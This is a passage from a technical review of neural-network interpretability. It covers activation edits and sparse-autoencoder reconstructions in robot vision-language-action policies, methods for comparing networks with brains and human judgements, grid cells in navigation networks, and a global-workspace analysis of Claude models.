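That argument holds only if the policy can still use the new image after the edit. The action expert of π0.5 has 18 layers, numbered 0 to 17, so the edit overwrites the last two. The only remaining step converts activations into movements, and it does not use the image. When the researchers also reused the random noise from the original run, as they did on the real arm, the edited policy output exactly the recorded action.

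The moved-object test is therefore close to playing back a recording of the arm's movements. A recording would miss the moved toy even if π0.5 had originally located it using vision. The same policy did reach the moved object when it ran without injection and with the matching instruction. The experiment shows that the expert's last layers specify a movement after any search for the object is finished. It is much weaker evidence about how the policy determined that movement.

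Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the injected activations are far outside the normal range, but report that shifting activations at least as far in random directions does not make the robot follow task A. This rules out general confusion as the cause, but not playback. They also note that the positions might be relative to the scene instead of absolute. Shifting the whole scene would distinguish these possibilities, but they did not try it.

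The comparison between models has a similar problem, because the edit was weaker in SmolVLA. The researchers could overwrite only what each MLP block adds to the stream, so the rest of the stream continued to respond to the new scene. They attribute SmolVLA's lower override rate to its design, in which the action expert repeatedly reads from the vision-language part, but the weaker edit could also explain some of the difference.

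A smaller edit from the same study, made earlier in the network, gives better evidence about goals. In scenes where ten tasks were possible, Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words of the same length. Then, at layer 2 of π0.5's backbone, they added one direction, calculated from the difference between the activations for the true instruction and those for the filler. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 139 with the true instruction, 6 with a random direction and 2 with a direction from another task.

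In this case the later layers still had to process the image and produce the movement, so playback cannot explain the result. A similar edit worked in GR00T, X-VLA and SmolVLA, though SmolVLA needed a different vector for each word position. The edit failed in OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action expert. The edits restored only goals that each policy had already learned in the same scene, and the researchers did not test them against a competing instruction.

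*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) used more tightly controlled patches in three VLA models, at the start of an episode with both candidate objects in view. Its results suggest that the backbone combines the image and the instruction into geometric information, which the action expert reads from one to three adjacent layers. Policies that the researchers restricted based on this finding still completed whole tasks about as often as unrestricted ones, over 3,000 simulated trials and 100 real ones. This supports a role for spatial information that the policy computes from its visual input. Because the patches cover only the start of an episode, they could miss what matters during a grasp.

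Independent evidence also suggests that policies rely on remembered positions. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which moving the objects in LIBERO scenes cut π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. They also found that π0.5 failed on every layout in one block of 25 consecutive starting layouts, but succeeded on 23 and 20 of 25 in the neighbouring blocks. A policy that located objects equally well everywhere would be unlikely to fail in this way.

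### Accurate reconstructions that stop the robot

When Grant and colleagues replaced activations in π0.5's action expert with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them, the policy's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the reconstructions had an R² above 0.95.

This SAE averaged the vectors for the 50 planned actions, reconstructed the average, and replaced all 50 vectors with that reconstruction. Suppose two of the vectors are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the sign of the second number determines whether the gripper opens or closes. Their average is (10, 0). An SAE could reconstruct that average perfectly and still lose the difference between opening and closing. When the researchers reconstructed each action's vector separately, the success rate was 81.3%.

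Averaging did not harm every model:

| Model | No SAE | Separate reconstructions | One averaged reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5, action expert | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| GR00T N1.5, action expert | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| SmolVLA, action expert | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |

In GR00T and SmolVLA, the vectors for different actions are probably similar enough that their average can replace them. X-VLA did worse with separate reconstructions, even though their error was under 1%. Some of the damage comes from discarding the part of the activations that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. In a matched test with OpenVLA-OFT, keeping that part raised the averaged version's success rate from 0% to 73.3%. The researchers have no such result for π0.5.

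Separate reconstructions can also fail badly. In the original OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues trained an SAE at layer 16 that explained 99.9% of the variance, yet using its reconstructions cut success from 68% to zero. OpenVLA picks each of the seven numbers in an action from 256 bins, so a tiny error can push a number into the wrong bin, and these mistakes add up over a rollout. In many failed attempts the arm stopped moving, which left the camera image unchanged and kept the policy stuck. In π0.5, which outputs continuous values, Jin and colleagues' SAEs kept success above 95% at every layer they tested. Grant and colleagues report 81.3% for the same model's action expert, so the result depends on how the SAE is trained as well as on the policy.

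### Instructions that a policy encodes but may not need

Policies can also encode information about their instructions without relying on it. In every language-driven model that Grant and colleagues tested, a linear probe on the late layers identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy, yet some policies did well with no instruction at all. The scene alone is enough to identify the task in LIBERO Object, where each scene goes with one task, but not in LIBERO Goal, where ten tasks share a scene.

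| Model | Object, correct instruction | Object, empty | Goal, correct instruction | Goal, empty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96% | 98% | 12% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93% | 70% | 97% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60% | 94% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 91% | 32% | 93% | 6% |

Every model in the table lost more of its success when the scene left the task open. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. But π0.5 also lost most of its success on the Object tasks, and SmolVLA fell from 89% to zero there, so the scene is enough for only some models. An empty instruction is also an unusual input, which may disturb a policy for reasons unrelated to the missing information.

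In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training a VLA model without instructions from the start. It succeeded in 99.6% of LIBERO Object tasks, compared with 98.8% for the ordinary version with instructions, and came within eight points of the ordinary version on the Spatial and Long tasks. On LIBERO Goal it succeeded in only 9.8%, about the rate expected from picking one of the ten tasks at random, compared with 97.4% for the ordinary version.

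The reason lies in the training data, as a short piece of information theory shows. Write v for the scene, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is the information that the instruction and the action share once the scene is known. The right side is the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. If each scene has only one instruction, the right side is zero, and the model can learn from the demonstrations without using the instruction. Lian and colleagues show that a model can do without instructions in such scenes, but not that a model trained with instructions ignores them.

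At the University of Manchester, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for smaller effects inside π0.5 and a newer version of GR00T, N1.7. Using recorded demonstrations, they altered the instruction in five ways:

- a synonym for a noun or verb
- a broader term, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- a reversed direction, such as "right" for "left"
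- an object that was not in the scene
- an empty instruction

They then patched activations from the run with the correct instruction into the altered run, one layer of the action expert at a time, and measured how much the error in the predicted action changed.

Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and empty instructions. Synonyms and broader terms had little effect, as one would hope, but naming objects that weren't there also had little effect. In GR00T, it had almost the same effect as using a synonym. GR00T was more sensitive to language overall and reacted more to nouns, while π0.5 reacted more to verbs. The effects were strongest in GR00T's early layers, while in π0.5 they were spread over the earliest layers and some later ones.

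The results for π0.5 are less reliable. To save computing time, Wulff and Cangelosi estimated most effects from gradients and checked some by actually patching the activations. The estimates correlated with the real effects at 0.95 in GR00T but only 0.09 in π0.5, where the effect of reversed directions had the opposite sign. They also did not run any rollouts. An altered instruction can change the predicted action without changing whether the task succeeds, so their findings are compatible with those of Grant and colleagues.

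Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* that an instruction can also mislead. In six VLA models, the arm often reached for the place where an object had been during training. Sometimes it did the scene's original task despite a new instruction, which fits the idea that the scene affects movement more than the instruction does. In other cases, the object's name seemed to make the arm reach for the old location. This second pattern conflicts with a result from Grant and colleagues, who changed the object's name in fixed scenes and found no significant change in where π0.5's gripper ended up.

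Zhang and colleagues then blocked two routes through π0.5, one at a time. When they blocked the route from the instruction through the image to the action, the arm no longer reached any moved targets. When they blocked the direct route from the instruction to the action, it reached more of them than with both routes open. So π0.5 uses the image to find a moved object, but a remembered location often overrides it. Overwriting the last layers of the action expert could not have revealed this conflict, because the policy has already selected a movement by the time it reaches those layers.

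## Comparing network representations with brains and human judgements

Researchers can rarely manipulate a human brain as precisely as they can overwrite a robot policy's activations. Cognitive scientists who want to know whether a network represents images as people do therefore mostly compare responses. They show the same pictures to both and measure how well the network's activations match people's brain responses or judgements. Matching activations to brain responses is difficult partly because the network's units have no natural counterparts in the cortex, so there is no obvious way to align the two sets of measurements.

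### Comparing the distances between stimuli

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by comparing distances instead of units. As *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes, researchers measure how differently one system responds to each pair of stimuli, put these distances in a table, do the same for the other system, and correlate the two tables.

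Suppose a network layer has two units, and a brain region has three voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures. They respond to four pictures as follows:

| Picture | Network layer | Brain region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | (1, 5) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Dog | (2, 5) | (3, 2, 0) |
| Car | (6, 1) | (0, 0, 4) |
| Bus | (6, 3) | (1, 0, 4) |

The distance between two responses is the square root of the summed squared differences. For the cat and the car in the network, that is √(5² + 4²), or 6.4. Four pictures make six pairs:

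| Pair | Network distance | Rank | Brain distance | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat and dog | 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Car and bus | 2.0 | 2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Dog and bus | 4.5 | 3 | 4.9 | 4 |
| Cat and bus | 5.4 | 4 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Dog and car | 5.7 | 5 | 5.4 | 6 |
| Cat and car | 6.4 | 6 | 5.0 | 5 |

Nili and colleagues recommend correlating the ranks, because a scanner may stretch some distances more than others. With d as the difference in rank and n as the number of pairs, Spearman's rank correlation is:

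ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Every rank differs by 1, so ρ = 1 − 36/210, or 0.83.

This apparently close agreement comes mostly from both systems separating animals from vehicles. If the brain's ordering were the reverse of the network's within the two same-category pairs and within the four mixed pairs, ρ would still be 0.37. The choice of correlation also affects which model ranks highest. In Nili and colleagues' simulated data, where the true model was known, Spearman's correlation ranked two crude category models above it, while Kendall's τ_A, another rank correlation, ranked it first.

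Machine-learning researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. It subtracts each unit's average activation, multiplies the activation vectors for every pair of stimuli to get a table of similarities, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two systems' tables. If X and Y hold the centred activations, with one row per stimulus, then:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if one system's activations are a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other's. For the four pictures it is 0.96, compared with 0.83 from RSA, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

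### Predicting brain responses from activations

An encoding model predicts each brain response directly from the network's activations. For one voxel or neuron, the prediction is:

r = w · h + b

Here h is the activation vector for a picture. Researchers fit w and b by ridge regression, as for a probe, but the target is a measured brain response instead of a label. They then predict the responses to held-out pictures and correlate these predictions with the measurements.

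Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, argue that a claim about an encoding or decoding model can be no broader than the test behind it. If the model is tested on new scans of the pictures used to fit it, the claim can cover only those pictures. Testing it on new photographs supports a claim about photographs of that kind, and a different kind of image is an even harder test.

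Brain responses to the same picture vary from one showing to the next, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1 with them. The highest correlation a model could reach given this variation is called the noise ceiling. If a voxel's responses to two showings of the same set of pictures correlate at 0.64, a perfect model would correlate at √0.64, or 0.8, with either showing. A network that correlates at 0.6 then has a noise-corrected score of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

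For RSA, Nili and colleagues estimate the ceiling from how well people agree. Correlating each person's table with the average of everyone else's gives a lower bound, and including that person in the average gives an upper bound. If a model reaches a ceiling of 0.3, no other model can do much better on those data, but cleaner data might still reveal errors in the model.

Regression can find a match where RSA does not, because it can freely reweight and mix the network's units. It is therefore risky to conclude from a good fit that the brain uses the same features as the network, a mistake that Kriegeskorte and Douglas discuss as the "feature fallacy". Suppose a voxel's response is 2L + R, where L and R are the units of the light-sensor network. A second network with units L + R and L − R predicts the voxel equally well, since 1.5(L + R) + 0.5(L − R) is also 2L + R. A penalty on large weights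 narrows the choice of features but does not identify which ones the brain uses.

### How networks became models of vision

In 2014 Yamins, Hong and colleagues published *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. According to *STSBench*, a dataset paper on the visual cortex, they found that convolutional networks trained to recognise objects predicted the responses of neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of object vision, very well. This was surprising because the networks had not been trained to resemble a brain. Later studies matched early layers to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and later layers to V4 and IT.

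*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare 37 models with human brain scans and recordings from monkey neurons. Models that categorised objects better also resembled the inferior temporal (IT) cortex more closely.

Encoding scores can now be very high. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* mapped each layer of a convolutional network to electrodes in macaque cortex and tested the mapping on held-out images. The best layer for V4 had a noise-corrected correlation of 0.95, and a later layer reached 0.88 for IT.

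The link between how well a network recognises objects and how closely it resembles the brain has weakened since 2014. According to *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026), the Brain-Score benchmark showed in 2018 that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy are not necessarily more brain-like. The survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023) describes a 2022 result in which networks trained without category labels matched brain responses as well as networks trained with them. This result conflicts with the title of Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's paper, though the unsupervised models of 2014 were much cruder.

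The match between layers and brain areas is also less informative than it looks. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on brain scans from V1 to V4. A network with a separate branch for each area could predict the responses even though its representations did not follow the brain's order. An encoding model can therefore be accurate without a hierarchy, even if the brain has one.

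### Which properties people and networks use

A single similarity score does not show which properties two systems share. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) tried to identify these properties by giving a network a test designed for people, in which the participant sees three objects and picks the odd one out. They had 4.7 million human choices about pictures of 1,854 objects. They tested VGG-16, an image classifier popular with cognitive scientists, on 24,102 pictures of the same objects.

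VGG-16 does not directly output the odd one out of three pictures, so the researchers calculated it from the activations in the last hidden layer. They took the dot product of the activation vectors for each pair of pictures, treated the pair with the largest product as the most similar, and chose the remaining picture as the odd one out. For example, if the vectors are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3), the dot products are 2 for the first and second pictures, 0 for the first and third, and 3 for the second and third, so the first picture is the odd one out.

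The method learned one short list of dimensions to predict VGG-16's 20 million choices and another to predict the human ones. Each object has a score of zero or more on each dimension, and most scores are near zero. The method found 70 dimensions for VGG-16 and 68 for people. Raters who did not know which system a dimension came from judged whether it was visual ("round", "green"), semantic ("food", "technology"), mixed or unclear. Semantic dimensions dominated in people, while visual and mixed ones dominated in VGG-16. Four other networks had a similar visual bias. The bias was smaller in CLIP, which learned to match images with captions.

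RSA gave a moderate correlation of 0.55 between the network and humans. The best-matched pair of dimensions correlated at 0.80, but the agreement was spread across many dimensions, and it took 40 of the network's dimensions to account for 95% of what the network could explain about human similarity judgements.

The most useful result is that a label can evidently pass the usual interpretability checks and still describe a dimension only roughly. Mahner and colleagues checked the network's dimensions with heat maps, synthesised images and edited photographs, and all three methods seemed to confirm what the dimensions meant. The comparison with people then revealed errors in the labels. Some pictures of animals scored low on the network's "animal" dimension, while cages and mesh scored high. A "string" dimension included things that were not string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

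The visual bias may partly reflect the difference in tasks. People asked to pick the odd one out can draw on everything they know about an object, while VGG-16's last hidden layer only has to help choose among 1,000 categories. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people might also rely on visual properties when they recognise objects quickly.

Some of the mismatch is also easy to correct. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) found in *Human alignment of neural network representations* that a linear transformation learned from one set of human judgements substantially improved a network's match with two other sets. The networks therefore contained much of the relevant information but weighted it differently from people. The training data and objective affected the match much more than network size or architecture, which had almost no effect. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations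 across abstraction levels*, a model trained on human odd-one-out choices predicted 61.7% of new ones, compared with 33.3% for guessing and close to the noise ceiling of 66.67%.

### Language models and the visual cortex

Language models can also serve as models of the brain, even of its visual areas. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which a language model's activations for captions of scenes predicted people's brain responses to those scenes better than vision models did. It also cites evidence that such predictions depend almost entirely on the nouns in the captions. If so, the match would show only that both the language model and the brain represent which things are in a scene, not that both represent how those things are related.

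Lad and colleagues used a language model to describe single neurons in macaque monkeys, 438 in V1 and 205 in V4. They began with a "digital twin", a deep network trained to predict each neuron's response to natural images. They ran 1.2 million photographs through the twin and picked the 15 with the highest predicted response for each neuron and the 15 with the lowest. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote captions for these pictures and summarised what each set had in common. An image generator then made new pictures from the summaries, and the twin predicted the neuron's response to them.

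In V4, pictures meant to excite a neuron raised its predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural images in 96.1% of cases, compared with about 10% for random photographs. Pictures meant to suppress it lowered the predicted response below the 5th percentile in 97.6% of cases. In V1, suppression worked for only 56% of neurons, perhaps because the fine patterns of edges that V1 responds to are hard to describe in words.

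As with the automatic naming of units in artificial networks, a description can pass this test without naming the property that matters. More importantly, no monkey saw the generated pictures. The same twin selected the original photographs and scored the generated ones, so if it mispredicts a neuron's responses, the error may affect both steps.

### Using the brain to map a network

In *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*, Yang, Gee and Shi (2024), of the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics laboratory, reversed the usual comparison by using the brain to find out what a network's layers do, since neuroscientists know roughly what many visual areas do. The researchers used scans of three people looking at thousands of photographs to train an encoding model that selects which layers and image locations to use for each voxel. Requiring similar selections for neighbouring voxels made the results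 more stable.

If a voxel gives weight ω_l to layer l of a network with L layers, and the weights add up to 1, the voxel's position in the network is:

position = Σ ω_l (l − 1)/(L − 1)

A voxel that divides its weight equally between the first two of three layers has a position of 0.25. Yang and colleagues gave each brain area an ideal position, from 0 for V1 to 1 for an area that responds to bodies, and fitted a line through the actual positions. A slope of 1 would mean that the network's layers follow the brain's order perfectly. R² measures how well the networks predict the voxels. All the networks in the table are vision transformers.

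| Network | What it learned to do | R², base size | Slope, base size | R², largest | Slope, largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | Match images with captions | 0.131 | 0.50 | 0.132 | 0.53 |
| ImageNet | Name the object | 0.121 | 0.39 | 0.117 | 0.27 |
| SAM | Outline objects | 0.111 | 0.15 | 0.120 | 0.08 |
| DINOv2 | Learn without labels | 0.128 | 0.41 | 0.123 | 0.16 |
| MAE | Fill in hidden parts of images | 0.128 | 0.32 | 0.132 | 0.20 |
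| MoCov3 | Learn without labels | 0.127 | 0.33 | 0.124 | 0.30 |

The R² values are low partly because Yang and colleagues did not average repeated scans or correct for noise. CLIP was the only network whose slope rose with size, but the larger CLIP was also trained on about seven times as much data, so size may not explain the rise.

The map also shows that the ImageNet classifier's last layer matched a middle stage of the visual system rather than the end. This suggests that naming an object from a fixed list is a simpler task than matching a caption.

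Yang and colleagues then retrained four base-size networks on small sets of skin-cancer or satellite images. They conclude that networks with a brain-like hierarchy forget less, but their numbers support this only weakly. Retraining on satellite images cut the R² of CLIP from 0.131 to 0.112 and that of MAE from 0.128 to 0.113. DINOv2 fell further, from 0.128 to 0.082, although its slope had been steeper than MAE's. They also measured forgetting mainly by the loss of brain prediction rather than by performance on the networks' original tasks.

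### Different networks with nearly equal scores

At base size, the six networks in the table have R² values between 0.111 and 0.131, but their slopes range from 0.15 to 0.50. Networks can therefore organise their layers very differently and still predict the brain about equally well.

Conwell, Prince and colleagues found the same on a much larger scale, in work first released under a title that begins *What can 1.8 billion regressions tell us*. They compared 224 networks and changed one factor at a time where they could. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted activity in visual cortex about equally well, as did networks with quite different training objectives. The images used in training made the largest difference. These scores can therefore hardly test whether the brain is convolutional or learns from labels.

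The scores can still rule out some models. Untrained networks usually score worse, and the title of one study of hearing states its conclusion: *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*. Kriegeskorte and Douglas had already argued that one model's success constrains theory very little and that progress comes from comparing many models, but this is difficult when so many score about the same.

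One explanation is that successful networks learn much the same thing from natural images, and that this shared part is what predicts brain activity. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* offers some support from human judgements. It broke down the representations of 162 vision models into dimensions and separated those that recur across models from those that do not. The recurring half predicted people's odd-one-out choices with an accuracy of 0.42, and the model-specific half with 0.37, where chance is 0.33. The difference is reliable, but neither half predicts these choices well. Another explanation is that brain scans of people looking at ordinary photographs are too coarse to distinguish between the networks, in which case researchers need different stimuli.

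### Pictures that are the same only to the network

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made stimuli called model metamers in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer produces the same activations as a natural input in some layer of a network. In the light-sensor network, readings of 9 and 6 are a metamer of 5 and 2 because both pairs produce the activations (3, 0), but a person would notice that the first pair is much brighter.

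For an image classifier, the researchers start with noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to reduce the difference:

loss = ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖²

Here x is a natural image, x′ is the synthetic one, and h is a layer's activation vector. When the loss is close to zero, every later layer receives almost the same input for both images, so the network gives both the same label. If the network discards only the details that people also ignore, people should recognise x′ too.

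People could often recognise metamers from early layers, but those from the late layers of leading vision and hearing networks were often completely unrecognisable. Changes to the networks, including training them to resist small malicious changes to their inputs, made the metamers easier to recognise but did not eliminate the difference between the networks and people.

These networks are flawed because they discard differences that people see at once. Having metamers is not itself a flaw, since any classifier has to discard information. Other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers that people failed to recognise, so much of what a network discards is specific to that network and not something the task requires it to discard. Feather and colleagues also found that networks with better brain-prediction scores did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Testing an encoding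 model on natural photographs can miss this problem because they almost never include a metamer.

### Do prediction scores test theories of vision?

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue that good prediction on a fixed set of images does not show which features produce it. Suppose the animals in a collection stand on grass and the vehicles stand on roads. A network that used only the background would separate the two groups, and could predict activity well in a brain region that responds to the animals themselves. Psychologists would test this by showing an animal on a road. Bowers and colleagues say that when researchers run controlled experiments of this kind, the networks account for almost none of the findings about human vision.

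Two of the published commentaries defend the networks. Golan, Taylor and colleagues reply that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis, so the failure of one network does not refute the approach. They point out that a network makes a prediction for any image, including those in psychologists' experiments, whereas most psychological theories cannot be applied directly to an image. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues object that Bowers and colleagues offer no better model, and want to add more comparisons with human behaviour to shared benchmarks such as Brain-Score.

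Both replies are reasonable, but neither justifies inferring a shared mechanism from a high score. If deep networks are only a language, good predictions from one network support only that network, and the support is weak given the near-ties among 224 networks. Adding controlled experiments to the benchmarks would answer much of the objection, provided researchers report each result separately, because an average over many tests could again hide the one that the networks fail.

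### Grid cells in navigation networks

The dispute over grid cells concerns single units rather than whole patterns. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) explains that a rat can find its way home in the dark by tracking its own movements, which is called path integration. Each grid cell in the rat's brain fires at many places, which form a regular triangular lattice across the floor.

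Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain why such a code is useful. Suppose three cells take turns firing along a corridor in a pattern that repeats every 3 metres, and four others do so in a pattern that repeats every 4 metres. Counting from 0, cell 1 of the first group and cell 3 of the second are active at 7 metres. One metre farther on, cell 2 of the first group and cell 0 of the second are active. Together the seven cells distinguish 12 positions, and each group can update itself using only its own active cell and the size of the step. It would take 12 place cells, which each fire at one location, to distinguish the same positions.

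In 2018 two groups reported units resembling grid cells in artificial networks. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei trained networks to work out their position from their movements, a task called path integration. They found units with grid-like and striped firing patterns, though the grids were often square. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino and colleagues found somewhat grid-like units in a larger network trained to navigate. It seemed that any system that learns path integration might develop grid cells, which would explain why the brain has them.

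Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) challenged this in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience*. According to *Grid cells and their potential application in AI* (2022), they tested hundreds of networks, and most did not develop grid cells. The grids appeared only with particular settings and a particular training target, called a difference of Gaussians. At distance d from the centre of a simulated place cell, such a target could be:

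T(d) = e^(−d²/2) − ¼e^(−d²/8)

This target is 0.75 at the centre and about −0.07 at a distance of 3, with a slightly negative ring around the peak. Very long and very short waves contribute little to this shape, so it has one preferred wavelength in between. A network that must produce the target as a weighted sum does best if its units represent waves of that length. Three such waves, at 60 degrees to one another, add up to a triangular lattice. An ordinary Gaussian has no preferred wavelength, and it describes real place cells better. Much of the pattern that the researchers later found therefore came from their choice of target.

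The defenders, led by Sorscher, replied with a theory of when grids should appear, and Schaeffer and colleagues answered with two more papers. Dorrell and Whittington do not think the need for special settings is fatal, since the brain might happen to use them. They consider the unrealistic place cells a more serious problem. They also note that the units in Banino and colleagues' network may be no more grid-like than smoothed noise.

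Their review still finds a role for path integration. Without it, the difference-of-Gaussians target produces grids in two orientations 30 degrees apart, a pattern not found in rats. Adding path integration aligns the grids. Real grid cells also come in several groups with different spacings. Networks have developed several such groups without researchers building them in, but only when the training objective stopped rewarding them for separating places that were already easy to tell apart. Schaeffer's group itself trained one of these networks in 2023. Grid cells may therefore still be a good solution to path integration under the right constraints, even though training on path integration alone does not reliably produce them.

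A grid-like unit is weak evidence about what a network computes. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, report grid-like behaviour even in networks trained on tasks unrelated to space.

Ablation shows more clearly whether networks and brains use similar-looking units in the same way. Dorrell and Whittington describe two studies in which path-integrating networks relied on units with striped firing patterns and could still track their position without their grid cells. In rodents, a genetic change that disrupted grid cells but spared other spatial cells impaired path integration. Although the grid cells look alike in both systems, the animals apparently need them for path integration and the networks don't.

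## Looking for cognitive processes inside language models

Grid cells show that a resemblance between units proves little. Psychological theories allow a different kind of comparison, because many of them describe a mental process by what it does rather than by which neurons carry it out. Researchers can therefore look for the same functions in a language model.

To look for a cognitive process inside a language model, researchers first list the functional properties that a theory of the process predicts. They use one of those properties to find candidate representations in the network, then check whether the candidates have the others. The property used in the search is weak evidence for the theory, because the researchers selected for it. The other properties are better evidence, as long as they don't follow automatically from the one used in the search.

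### A theory of conscious access

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, tests language models against global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to this theory, the brain contains many specialised processors, such as those for vision and movement, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. Most of what they do is unconscious. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that many of the processors can read.

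"Conscious" here means accessible, in the sense that a person can talk about the information and reason with it. Philosophers distinguish this from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like. Gurnee and colleagues tested for five properties of accessible information:

- **Report:** a person can put it into words when asked.
- **Directed modulation:** a person can deliberately bring it to mind and hold it there.
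- **Internal reasoning:** it carries the intermediate steps of deliberate thought.
- **Flexible generalisation:** many different mental operations can use it.
- **Selectivity:** most of the brain's processing goes on without it.

Gurnee and colleagues based their search on what the model can report, using the Jacobian lens's direction for each token. They define the "J-space" as the set of activations that are sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. Any activation vector can be split into a J-space part, which is the closest such sum, and a remainder.

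The main intervention swaps two concepts. If the directions for "spider" and "ant" are the first two coordinates of an activation, the swap changes (4, 1, 7) to (1, 4, 7) and leaves the rest unchanged. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had silently picked a sport and was about to name it, swapping "soccer" for "rugby" changed its answer to "rugby".

To test whether directions outside the J-space would work just as well, the researchers also built a vector for each concept without using the lens. On average, the J-space part of such a vector held only 6–7% of its variance. Yet swapping that part put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder at the same strength. This large difference is not surprising, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output, so the other four properties are a harder test.

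### Holding a concept in mind while writing something else

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens's top word in several layers was "orange". When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successively later layers. In the last few layers, it switched to the rest of "crookedly". The model output only the copied sentence.

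Some of this apparently deliberate control is probably priming, because merely mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the J-space almost as often as telling the model to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept also made little difference, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. However, calling the concept irrelevant to the task reduced its presence well below the level that a mention alone produced, which is better evidence of control.

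Another experiment separated imagining a property from perceiving it. The researchers showed the model JavaScript and told it to imagine the code was Python. This raised "python" in the lens by several standard deviations, but it moved a probe for Python code, with its J-space part removed, by no more than about one. Real Python moved such probes by three to six standard deviations. The instruction therefore added a label to the J-space without changing how the model represented the code itself.

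### Hidden steps of a calculation

Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49 without writing out the intermediate steps. With the layers renumbered from 0 to 100, the lens's top word at the end of the prompt became "21" around layer 71, "42" about eight layers later, and "49" only in the final layers, which is the order in which a person would calculate them. Patching activations at different depths confirmed that each value affected the answer at about the depth where the lens showed it.

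Swapping one internal representation for another tests whether a model uses hidden intermediate steps to reach its answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing the model's representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions with one hidden step, these swaps produced the predicted new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

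The best layers for swapping the hidden step were earlier than the best layers for swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. The model therefore seems to use "spider" before it has worked out "8". This makes it less likely that the swap changes the answer directly because the "spider" direction already contains some "8".

The researchers also fitted probes for the hidden steps without using the lens, then split each probe into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10–15% of the probe's variance.

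| What they swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
| --- | --- |
| Lens directions | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space values held fixed | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by putting the concept back into the J-space in later layers. This is the strongest result in the paper, because a direction that makes a model say "spider" could have been different from the one its later layers use to look up the number of legs.

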